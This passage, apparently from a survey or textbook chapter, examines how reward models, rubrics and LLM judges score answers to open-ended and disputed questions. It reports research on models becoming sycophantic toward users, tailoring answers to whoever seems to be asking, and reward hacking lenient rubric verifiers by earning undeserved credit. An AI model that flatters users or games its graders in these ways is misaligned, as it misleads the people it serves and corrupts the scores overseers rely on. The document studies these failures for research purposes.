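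The method can't identify the hidden difference. Carelessness counts as hidden context too, so a low r² might mean that raters have different values or that they were tired. The paper recommends that people read the answers with wide spreads, which seems right, but its automatic use of the spread is less suitable for moral questions. To guard against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help), it scores each answer by nearly the worst value in its range. With one version of the method, the harmful response outscored the safe one on 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model. On a disputed question, the same rule would penalise any essay that some raters strongly dislike, so the safest essay would be one that concludes nothing. Another option is to learn a separate reward model for each person instead of pooling their preferences, as Blair,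 Larson and Law (2025) do in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*.

### Whose opinions score highest

Reward models score some opinions higher than others, and researchers can measure this by having the models score opposing statements. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had a language model write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style and length. They tested three openly available reward models, and all three gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores. The difference was greater in larger models, although the models also differed in their training data. The lean was strong on climate change, for example, but on taxation the right-leaning statements scored higher.

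This is close to a conclusion-swap test, but the items are bare statements with no reasoning, so it shows which conclusions the models score higher when no argument is given. Statements matched for style can still differ in accuracy. A right-leaning statement about the climate ought to score lower if it contradicts established science. The results on taxes are harder to explain by accuracy, because much of the dispute about taxes is over what is fair.

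Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put 493 questions from American opinion surveys to seven reward models. For each question, Elle converted the scores of the possible answers into percentages and compared them with the replies of 60 demographic groups. How well a model matched people in general depended mostly on the model, but the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well. Elle found no evidence that instructions in the prompt could steer the models away from their social biases.

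These findings seem inconsistent with a left lean, even though both studies tested UltraRM and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The most likely explanation is that the studies measure different things. A reward model can give a higher score to the union-friendly statement in a pair and still resemble Southern respondents across hundreds of questions about science, family and work, many of which don't divide the parties. There may also be a statistical reason. If a reward model's scores are close together, the resulting percentages will be nearly even and will best match the groups that were most divided among themselves. Both studies found a consistent pattern across several reward models, which is enough to reject the idea that the scores are neutral but doesn't support a simple label such as "liberal".

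### Agreeing with the user

A sycophantic reward model favours whichever side the user is on, whereas one with a fixed bias favours the same side for every user. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues analysed Anthropic's comparison data and found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities. They also found that training against preference models sometimes led models to agree with users at the expense of truth. Later work has mostly tried to explain how raters' mild preference for agreement becomes a strong tendency in a model.

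According to Shapira and colleagues, training increases agreement with users' false beliefs if agreeing responses are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. When training pressure is light, this happens if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. If the difference is 0.2 and the KL penalty coefficient is 0.1, a model that began by agreeing half the time ends up agreeing 88% of the time. Balancing the data politically doesn't prevent this, because the reward depends on whether the answer matches the user's views. A progressive and a conservative can ask the same question and each receive an answer tilted toward their own views.

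To measure how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion to each. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had a higher average score. Sampling several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

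Questions without an answer key are probably more prone to sycophancy. Mathematically, training has little to amplify when the starting model almost always gives the same answer regardless of the user, as it might for the capital of France. On whether to ration health care by age, a starting model may well argue either way, so a small bonus for agreement can shift its answers a lot. Penalizing agreement is also harder on such questions. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing responses to stop sycophancy from growing, but it applies only where the user's belief is false. If the user holds a defensible view, a penalty for agreeing would punish a good essay that happens to reach the user's conclusion. It would be better to require that an essay's score stay the same when the user's stated opinion changes.

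Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how the political answers of six chat models change with the user's stated politics. The models answered 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party, and their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of them. When the prompt began with the user saying "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share dropped to 14–43%. A progressive introduction moved the answers much less, partly because most were already close to those of Democrats. When asked which answer a user with no stated politics wanted to hear, the models mostly named the Democratic one. Part of the left lean that researchers have measured in chat models may therefore be sycophancy toward whoever seems to be asking. A user who asks for the best conservative case should get one, but these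 users asked for the model's own view and got answers that reflected its estimate of theirs.

Sycophancy became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that such regressions come from giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. They also conjecture that the bias toward agreement is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the response, because that person will like having their own misconceptions confirmed.

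Experiments on users make that conjecture plausible. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did when answering the same requests for advice. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every selected post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. In one example reported by the technology site The Decoder, a visitor had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the visitor's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that there were no bins.

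The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how such replies affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants read about imagined conflicts. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made no significant difference. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers two of the three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality. A reward model trained on those ratings would reward the behaviour that made people less willing to apologise.

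A forum's verdict doesn't establish who was right, and the human replies in the comparison probably reflect American norms, so some of the affirmed writers may have had a fair case. But the preprint also reports that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. A reply that leaves out the other side fails the user even if the user was in the right. Sycophancy can also impair learning. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with a chatbot, found that a less sycophantic version moved more of their wrong beliefs towards neutral or correct ones.

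*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions in which some users valued ChatGPT's validation as emotional support. Others worried that it endorsed harmful thoughts, or said that its feedback had become meaningless because it would praise anything. Both views can be right. Someone in distress may need comfort before criticism, but someone who asks whether an argument holds up learns nothing from a reply that would have been the same for any argument.

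### Agreeing with the majority

When raters of different opinions judge the same answers, pooling their judgments rewards the conclusions that most of them share, or the compromise that does best in a Borda count. This is a majority only of the people a developer hired or whose clicks it collected, and they may not resemble the public, as the Pell Grant example shows. Some developers also filter for consensus. To build training data from written feedback, Wang and colleagues extracted about 1.2 million criteria that annotators had applied to answers, such as clarity or accuracy. They kept a criterion only if all the other annotators of that answer had mentioned something similar, which left about 100,000. This is a sensible way to remove careless remarks about computer code, but on a moral question it would also remove any consideration that only one side raised.

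*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how reward models handle divided opinion. It uses "open-ended" broadly, to include slogans and stories. The researchers took prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot and collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 judgments on each of 500 response pairs. They then compared the average human ratings with scores from six leading reward models and four LLM judges. The scores tracked human ratings noticeably less well for responses that people disagreed about and for responses that people rated about equally good.

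Some of that drop would occur even with a perfect scorer. Correlations shrink among answers of similar quality because there is less variation to predict, and an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the ratings are far apart. The result therefore doesn't establish that reward models are biased towards the majority, but it does show that their scores are least informative when answers are similar in quality or raters disagree, which is when informative scores matter most for open-ended questions.

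Training on such scores can make a model's output less varied, as Li and colleagues found with their Llama model. This happens because training turns a small gap in scores into a near-certainty, as in the table above. On disputed questions, the model stops making the arguments that only a minority of raters found persuasive, including any that the majority would have accepted after hearing them properly.

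Jiang and colleagues argue that the loss of variety extends across the industry. They sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 prompts and measured similarity on a scale where responses to unrelated prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to one prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

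Researchers dispute how much of this is a real convergence of ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two replies to the same prompt will share a topic and some vocabulary, so replies to unrelated prompts make a poor baseline. When they compared replies that expressed different ideas to the same prompt, 20–32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but nobody has measured how similar human answers to these prompts would be. Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the original paper's best-known example, in which metaphors about time fell into two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. In their own sample, they found a single dominant metaphor, the river, at 80%, and many rarer ones. Changing the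 prompt reliably increased variety, which suggests that training had made the alternatives rare without removing them.

Jiang and colleagues don't establish why models are alike. Shared training data could make them alike before any reward is involved, and the experiments don't separate that effect from the effect of preference training. Whatever the cause, someone who consults a second chatbot about a hard decision may mistake its agreement for an independent opinion.

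### Agreeing with the developer or the judge

Developers influence a reward model's values when they choose the raters, write the instructions and select an existing language model to adapt, though these decisions look purely technical. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of language model affects those values. The study used ten leading reward models, all adapted from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, to score every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and choice, while those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships. One developer had used the same preference data for two reward models, and the top answer was a form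 of "Freedom" for the Llama version and of "Love" for the Gemma version.

To rule out other explanations, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. With one dataset, reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models that other researchers had trained by a different method still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. One-word answers are a crude measure, and the scores of full essays might differ less. Even so, the reward models inherited a value from their base model, and training on raters' preferences did not fully replace it.

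Training a reward model for one chosen value can also instill others. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets of facts from which they had removed political content. In 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the models still gave higher scores to left-leaning statements, although the effect was much smaller than in ordinary reward models. Similarities of style explained the lean on one dataset but not clearly on the other three. Fulay and colleagues did not settle on a cause, but they suggest that models may learn during pretraining which topics are political and how each side talks about them.

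When an LLM judge replaces the raters, its own opinions enter the reward directly. Its prompt can even name an ethical theory to apply. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models adjust their answers to whoever seems to have written the prompt. Their models were answering survey questions, not grading essays, but if a judge does the same, its scores could lean towards what it thinks the developer wants. The developer would then mistake the scores for independent confirmation.

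People on the side the model disfavours may notice its lean and stop trusting it even on matters of fact. Fulay and colleagues raise this worry because trust in science already differs by party. The harm also extends to users in general, because everyone who uses a popular model gets the same lean, and none of them can tell which part of an answer came from the evidence and which from the choice of base model.

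### When the favoured values are intended

Developers can reply that every reward contains values, and that some of the values in theirs are there for good reason. They don't want a model to help with a poisoning as readily as with a harmless request, and most people would agree. The experiments on Anthropic's data show that choosing a value can work. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful response above the safe one on 52.4% of jailbreak prompts. One trained only on harmlessness did so on 3.7%, though it was no better than chance at telling which of two ordinary responses was more helpful. Someone had chosen harmlessness as a value and paid raters to apply it, and could measure both what it improved and what it made worse.

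The title of *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) extends this reply. If a political lean follows from values that developers are right to instil, such as avoiding harm, then removing the lean would mean giving up those values. That may be true of part of the lean, but the argument can't easily explain why reward models trained only on statements of fact also show it, or why the lean is reversed on taxes. A commitment to avoiding harm also doesn't by itself determine how much harm a given tax or labour law does.

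The reply also covers only values that somebody chose and is prepared to defend. Nobody appears to have decided that "Freedom" should outrank "Love", or that students should hear less about grants. Even a good reason for excluding a perspective does not justify marking down the reasoning within the perspectives that remain. A hospital might have sound legal grounds for telling its chatbot never to recommend rationing by age. But the essay that falsely claims the coin saves just as many years should not score higher just because it reaches the permitted conclusion.

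Much the same is true of users and majorities. A Catholic who asks for advice in keeping with her faith has supplied the perspective, and reasoning from it helps her. It becomes sycophancy when the answer leaves out an objection she would want to know about, or when a weak argument gets a higher reward because she already believes its conclusion. A majority can reasonably decide what counts as polite, but its size doesn't make an argument about who should get the last bed any better.

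A single score makes these distinctions hard to enforce. A reward model fitted to anonymous comparisons combines the developer's intended values with the raters' politics, the user's wish for approval and whatever tendencies it inherited from the base model. A developer who wants to defend one of these influences and remove the others has to find a way to state them separately.

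## Reference answers and rubrics

Giving the verifier an expert's answer for comparison makes a reward's standard visible, and so does writing down the criteria a good answer should meet. Either method can bring back the faults of an answer key, sometimes through a single criterion in a long rubric.

### Restoring an answer key

Su and colleagues built their training data from multiple-choice exam questions by deleting the wrong options and keeping the examiner's answer. Their verifier takes the question, the examiner's answer and the last line of the model's response, then outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In a softer version, the reward is roughly the probability that the verifier assigns to a match.

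Models trained with larger verifiers performed better. On school mathematics, a model reached 62.7% accuracy when a 72-billion-parameter verifier graded its answers during training, and 58.8% when a 7-billion-parameter one did. Because running a large verifier on every answer takes a lot of compute, Su and colleagues collected 160,000 of its judgments and trained a small model to reproduce them.

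The large verifier's verdicts also agreed closely with GPT-4o's. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for college subjects. Different models can therefore tell reliably whether an answer matches a reference, but their agreement doesn't show that the reference is the only good answer. If the examiner had written "the younger patient" for the hospital dilemma, the verifier would have the same faults as an answer key with that conclusion, because it reads only the last line of each response. The softer version doesn't help, since a score of 0.1 reflects doubt about the match, not partial credit for the argument. Deleting the other options is harmless when an examiner wrote them to be wrong, but on a disputed question one of them may be the other side's view.

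Zhang and colleagues made two-option questions that need no expert, because the reference is whichever answer someone preferred. They took about 20,000 pairs from three preference datasets, shuffled the order of the options and dropped questions that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time. If the options were two good essays about the hospital bed, the reference would record only which one a rater chose, and a model that picked the other for excellent reasons would get no reward.

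An answer key also filters out guesses less well when there are only two options. A model will hardly ever guess that 17 × 24 is 408, but it can guess the right one of two letters half the time. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt. If the model can't tell which answer is better, about eight responses will be right by luck, and GRPO will reinforce the reasoning in those eight and suppress it in the others. Luck averages out over many questions. On questions that split raters 70 to 30, the remaining signal trains the model to predict the majority.

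*Tournament Style RL*, a 2026 conference paper, scores new answers by comparing them with reference answers, without requiring them to match any reference. Before training, it gathers a small set of references that range from poor to good and ranks them. An LLM judge then compares each new answer with every reference, and the score is the share of comparisons that the answer wins. With ten references, an answer that beats seven scores 0.7, and one mistaken comparison changes the score by only 0.1. Scores remain comparable throughout training because the references stay the same. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), the model's own answers are compared with each other instead. Those answers improve as the model does, so the reward can stay flat while the model is still learning. With its fixed references, *Tournament Style RL* produced better results than existing methods on four subjective tasks,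 and people who compared the outputs blind agreed.

A sound answer can win every comparison even if it resembles none of the references, which suits stories and jokes. On a disputed question, though, the result depends on which conclusion the judge prefers. If the judge favours the younger patient, a good essay for a coin toss may lose to mediocre references that argue for that patient. Developers could avoid this by comparing each essay only with references that reach the same conclusion. The judge's preference would then not affect the score, but developers would still have to make sure that the two sets of references were equally hard to beat.

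### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric works like the marking scheme for an exam essay, with points for each thing the examiner wants to see. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned such schemes into rewards for about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions.

For each question, GPT-4o (for medicine) or o3-mini (for science) was given a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria that a grader could check one at a time. The same model labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A Pitfall criterion describes a common mistake and gives credit for avoiding it, as in "the response avoids misinformation". The model in training, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. The grades served as rewards for training the model with GRPO.

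Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning the criteria into a score. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula adds up the weights:

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, Pitfall criteria 0.9, Important criteria 0.7 and Optional criteria 0.3. An answer key is a special case of the formula in which the rubric's only criterion is that the answer is correct. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives the answer a single grade from 1 to 10, which the developers rescale to between 0 and 1.

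Training on the overall grade produced the better models. Compared with training on a judge that graded answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more convincing, because the test has an answer key and a persuasive style can't affect the score. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

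In a smaller experiment with 3,500 medical prompts, Gunjal and colleagues varied what the judge received during training.

| What the judge received | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

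A reference answer alone adds 7.8 points, a rubric written without one adds 8.1, and a rubric written from a reference answer adds 12.0. The rubric written without a reference therefore achieves about two-thirds of the largest gain, which is encouraging for questions where any reference answer would take a side.

The best rubrics, however, depend on the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues want rubrics to capture the conclusions needed for a correct answer, as well as the facts and reasoning. This makes sense in medicine, where an answer that misses a heart attack should not score well just because it is clearly organised. But on a disputed question, the same instruction would make the reference writer's opinion an Essential criterion.

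### A criterion that requires one conclusion

Suppose a developer has a rubric written from an expert's answer to the hospital dilemma, and the expert chose the younger patient. The rubric has four criteria, weighted 3, 2, 2 and 3. The table applies it to the two good answers and to a copy of each in which only the arithmetic is wrong.

| Answer | Correct arithmetic (3) | Answers the main objection (2) | Acknowledges disagreement (2) | Chooses the younger patient (3) | Score |
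|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, younger patient | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Good, coin | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong arithmetic, younger patient | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Wrong arithmetic, coin | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |

A good essay that the examiner disagrees with scores 0.7, which looks fair, but an essay that reaches the approved conclusion from wrong figures gets the same score. In a GRPO group of these four answers, the mean is 0.7, so the good essay for the coin has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from it.

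As training goes on, arithmetic errors become rare. A group might then contain two good essays for the younger patient, scoring 1.0 each, and two good ones for the coin, scoring 0.7 each. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation 0.15, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as an answer key listing the younger patient would produce. Seven-tenths of the rubric's score is for good reasoning, but once every essay is well reasoned, the other three-tenths determine which essays the model learns to write, and it will eventually stop arguing for the coin.

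The simplest fix is to replace the last criterion with one that an essay on either side can meet, such as "the recommendation follows from the reasons given". Both good essays then score 1.0. Criteria that depend on which side the essay takes can be stricter. An essay in favor of the younger patient would have to address the objection that counting years treats old people as worth less, and an essay in favor of the coin toss would have to acknowledge that it saves 10.5 fewer years on average.

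Some criteria favour a conclusion without naming it. "Explains why fairness cannot justify losing years of life" seems to test reasoning, but only an essay that argues for the younger patient can meet it. Developers can find such criteria by running the conclusion-swap test on each criterion separately. They take two strong essays with opposite conclusions and look for any criterion that one essay meets and the other could meet only by changing its conclusion.

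This is easier with explicit aggregation, because the developer can see that the conclusion is worth three points out of ten and remove that criterion. With an overall grade, the judge determines how much the missing conclusion matters, and the essay for the coin might get 4 or 9 out of 10. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as brittle but easier to interpret. On disputed questions, being able to find and delete a biased criterion may justify accepting a somewhat less capable model. Developers can also use rubrics to grade the reasoning a model writes before its answer, as in the moral-reasoning benchmark MoReBench.

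### Verifiers that give credit too easily

Even a well-designed rubric needs a verifier that applies it correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini, a relatively weak verifier, graded the answers in some training runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded them in others. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded the answers against the same rubrics. The panel had no part in training, so any difference between its scores and the verifier's came from the verifier, not the rubric.

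With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and calculated what share of that credit, by weight, all three panel members considered undeserved. With the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. These estimates are conservative, because credit counted as deserved if even one panel member thought it was.

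Results were similar on HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier kept improving until training ended.

The 53,447 cases of undeserved credit fell into three groups. In 36%, a criterion had several parts and the verifier accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

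These errors would be especially harmful for the criteria that matter most on open-ended questions. "States the strongest objection and answers it" has two parts, and a verifier that accepts only one will reward an essay that mentions the objection without answering it. "Explains why an equal claim to be saved could justify a coin toss" requires an argument, but a verifier that checks only the topic may accept the word "fairness". A model trained this way could learn to mention other perspectives without engaging with them.

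Errors of this kind are common in rubric grading. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, rubric judges err mostly by giving credit they should withhold. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini against the panel on science answers, it wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of its judgments and wrongly withheld it in only 4.4%. Training makes the imbalance worse because it rewards a model for finding criteria that the judge accepts too easily, but not for finding those it rejects too often.

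Models exploit a judge's weakness sooner when it is easier to find. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced a testbed in which researchers plant a known bias in the judge and observe how the model responds. *Checking the Checkers* reports that models exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. They took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task. A short trial run can therefore miss a weakness in the judge that a longer run would expose.

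Judge models can also reach a different verdict on a rule when they check it alongside others. In November 2026, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, compared how models judge a rule on its own and within a larger set. In one case, a chatbot had told a user who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over driving from someone drunker. GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong verifier, found that this broke a rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked all 57 rules at once. When verdicts differed, the judges were almost always more lenient with the larger set, and the inconsistency increased with the number of rules in every model tested. Prompting the judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but training them further and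 making the rules clearer did.

The rules in that study came from OpenAI's guidelines for its models' behaviour, and a rubric of 15 criteria is much shorter. But Mahmoud and colleagues' verifiers also judged all the criteria for an answer in one call. Grading 16 answers against 15 criteria takes 16 calls if each call covers the whole rubric and 240 if each covers one criterion. On disputed questions, separate calls are probably worthwhile for prohibitions such as "does not present the matter as settled", because a lenient judge overlooks violations.

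Another possible repair, used in *Judging the Judges* (2026), is to keep the rubric fixed and use a group of judges as the training signal. This should reduce errors that differ from judge to judge, but the weak and strong verifiers made a similar mix of errors, which suggests that judges share many of their weaknesses. A stronger judge doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a model trained against judges that reason before grading produced answers that also fooled the better judge researchers used to check the results.

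Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. With the weak verifier, it stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising. A developer can use this to decide when to stop training, but not to judge whether the rubric is fair, because the difference would presumably shrink in the same way if the rubric required one conclusion.

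### Rubrics that reward the wrong things

A model can also exploit a rubric that the verifier applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong verifier against the same model before training. The three panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

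The mix of criteria in the rubrics probably explains this. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or checking that claims were true. It is easier to list what a good answer includes than every way an answer can mislead or ramble. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criterion to meeting 42.5%, but it met a slightly smaller share of the second kind. Its answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

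This evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would have prevented the decline, and they ran each training configuration only once. The judges without a rubric might have biases of their own, but automated scoring's well-known bias toward longer answers would not explain their preference for the shorter answers here.

A rubric for an open-ended question could easily have the same imbalance. "Mentions utilitarian considerations", "mentions equal respect" and "mentions the views of disabled people" are all reasonable criteria, but together they reward an essay that gives each perspective a paragraph and never reasons properly from any of them. None of them penalizes an essay for inventing facts, such as claiming that the coin saves just as many years.

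Rubrics may penalise experts for leaving things out, even though doing so often makes their writing better. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news article, describes a study that Meta published in September 2026. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from published computer science papers and had a language model write a replacement of about the same length. LLM judges preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each section in the standard way, the model's version scored higher every time. The rubrics tended to reward breadth and fluency and penalise deliberate omissions.

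Meta's proposed fix is to test rubrics against expert writing. The researchers repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert passages outscored the model's. On held-out papers, the average gap between human and model scores went from −4.2 to +2.76 over seven rounds. They then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the new rubrics. In blind comparisons based on their own papers, they preferred its sections to the original model's by 16 to 2. As Novaknown points out, the whole study relies on 38 human judgments, which compared the trained model with the original, not with the experts. On Wikipedia articles, the trained model scored only 4.0 on a scale that put human writing at 10.

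The method assumes that the expert's passage is the better one. For an essay on a disputed question, revising the rubric until that passage scores higher could add the expert's conclusion to the criteria. A fairer version would use passages by experts on both sides and accept a rubric only if it scored each passage above a fluent imitation and did not rank one expert's passage above the other's.

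Bad rubrics can also be worse than none. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter models as judges on pairs of answers in which the worse answer had the more appealing style. The judge based on Qwen3 picked the better answer 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a high-quality rubric, and 49.3% with a low-quality one, which is no better than chance. The judge based on Tulu 3 showed the same pattern. When the models wrote their own rubrics and used one at random, their accuracy hardly changed. The results slightly overstate the benefit of good rubrics, because GPT-5 had rated the rubrics partly by how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one.

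*C2* trains the judge to reject misleading rubrics. The researchers generate 16 rubrics for each pair of answers and measure how far each one moves a model towards or away from the recorded preference. The rubric that moves the model furthest towards the preference is used as an example of a helpful rubric, and the one that moves it furthest away as an example of a misleading one. One model learns to write helpful rubrics, while the judge learns to recognise misleading ones and decide without them. With Qwen3, this raised accuracy on the full version of the same benchmark from 81.3% to 87.8%.

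When one answer is better, this is a sensible way to find good criteria. But suppose two essays on the hospital dilemma are equally good, and the rater happened to choose the one favouring the younger patient. An even-handed rubric would leave the judge undecided, so it would never be the most "helpful" of the 16. A rubric that treats saving years of life as all that matters in medical ethics would move the judge much further towards the recorded choice. On disputed questions, the procedure would therefore select the most one-sided rubrics available and train a model to write more rubrics like them.

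### Choosing which criterion to check

A fixed rubric can't list every possible mistake, so *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the critic, to look for mistakes in each answer the first model, the writer, produces. The critic names one requirement that the answer probably fails, for example that a birth date must be correct, and an external validator checks only that requirement. If the answer fails, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models learn from the results, so the critic keeps looking for new weaknesses as the writer removes old ones.

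*RLAC*, by Wu and colleagues, uses a stricter standard than a weighted sum. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every requirement, so its score is its score on the requirement where it does worst. In the hospital table, the essay that chose the younger patient because of wrong arithmetic scored 0.7. Under *RLAC* it would score 0 once the critic pointed to the arithmetic, however well it handled the objection. An answer with a false claim also gets no reward even if no rubric mentions that claim.

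Wu and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, using Wikipedia to check claims. When an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of its claims were correct. Training that checked every claim in every answer reached 86.7% accuracy and needed 5.7 times as many checks. Training against an ordinary reward model reached 72.3%. The method also improved code generation, where the critic proposed test cases.

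In both experiments, the validator could use a source outside the two models. Such sources also exist for the factual parts of an open-ended question, such as the survival rates in the hospital case or the price of a climate policy. But they cannot settle whether an essay has answered the strongest objection. The validator would have to be another LLM judge, which would bring the tendency to give credit too easily that Mahmoud and colleagues measured.

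The strict standard is also dangerous if the critic may attack conclusions. Suppose the critic objects that an essay arguing for the coin "fails to save the most years of life", and the validator agrees. The essay then scores 0, whereas the biased rubric would have given it 0.7. On disputed questions, developers would need to limit the critic to errors of fact and logic, and to violations of rules that apply to every side.

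### Rewriting the question

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *QUBRIC* that open-ended prompts lead to vague rubric criteria. For example, "Should age matter in medicine?" invites criteria such as "considers several viewpoints", which almost any essay can meet. But a model simply asked to narrow the question may add references to documents or events that don't exist. No answer can then satisfy the rubric, so every answer in the group scores 0 and GRPO gets no training signal.

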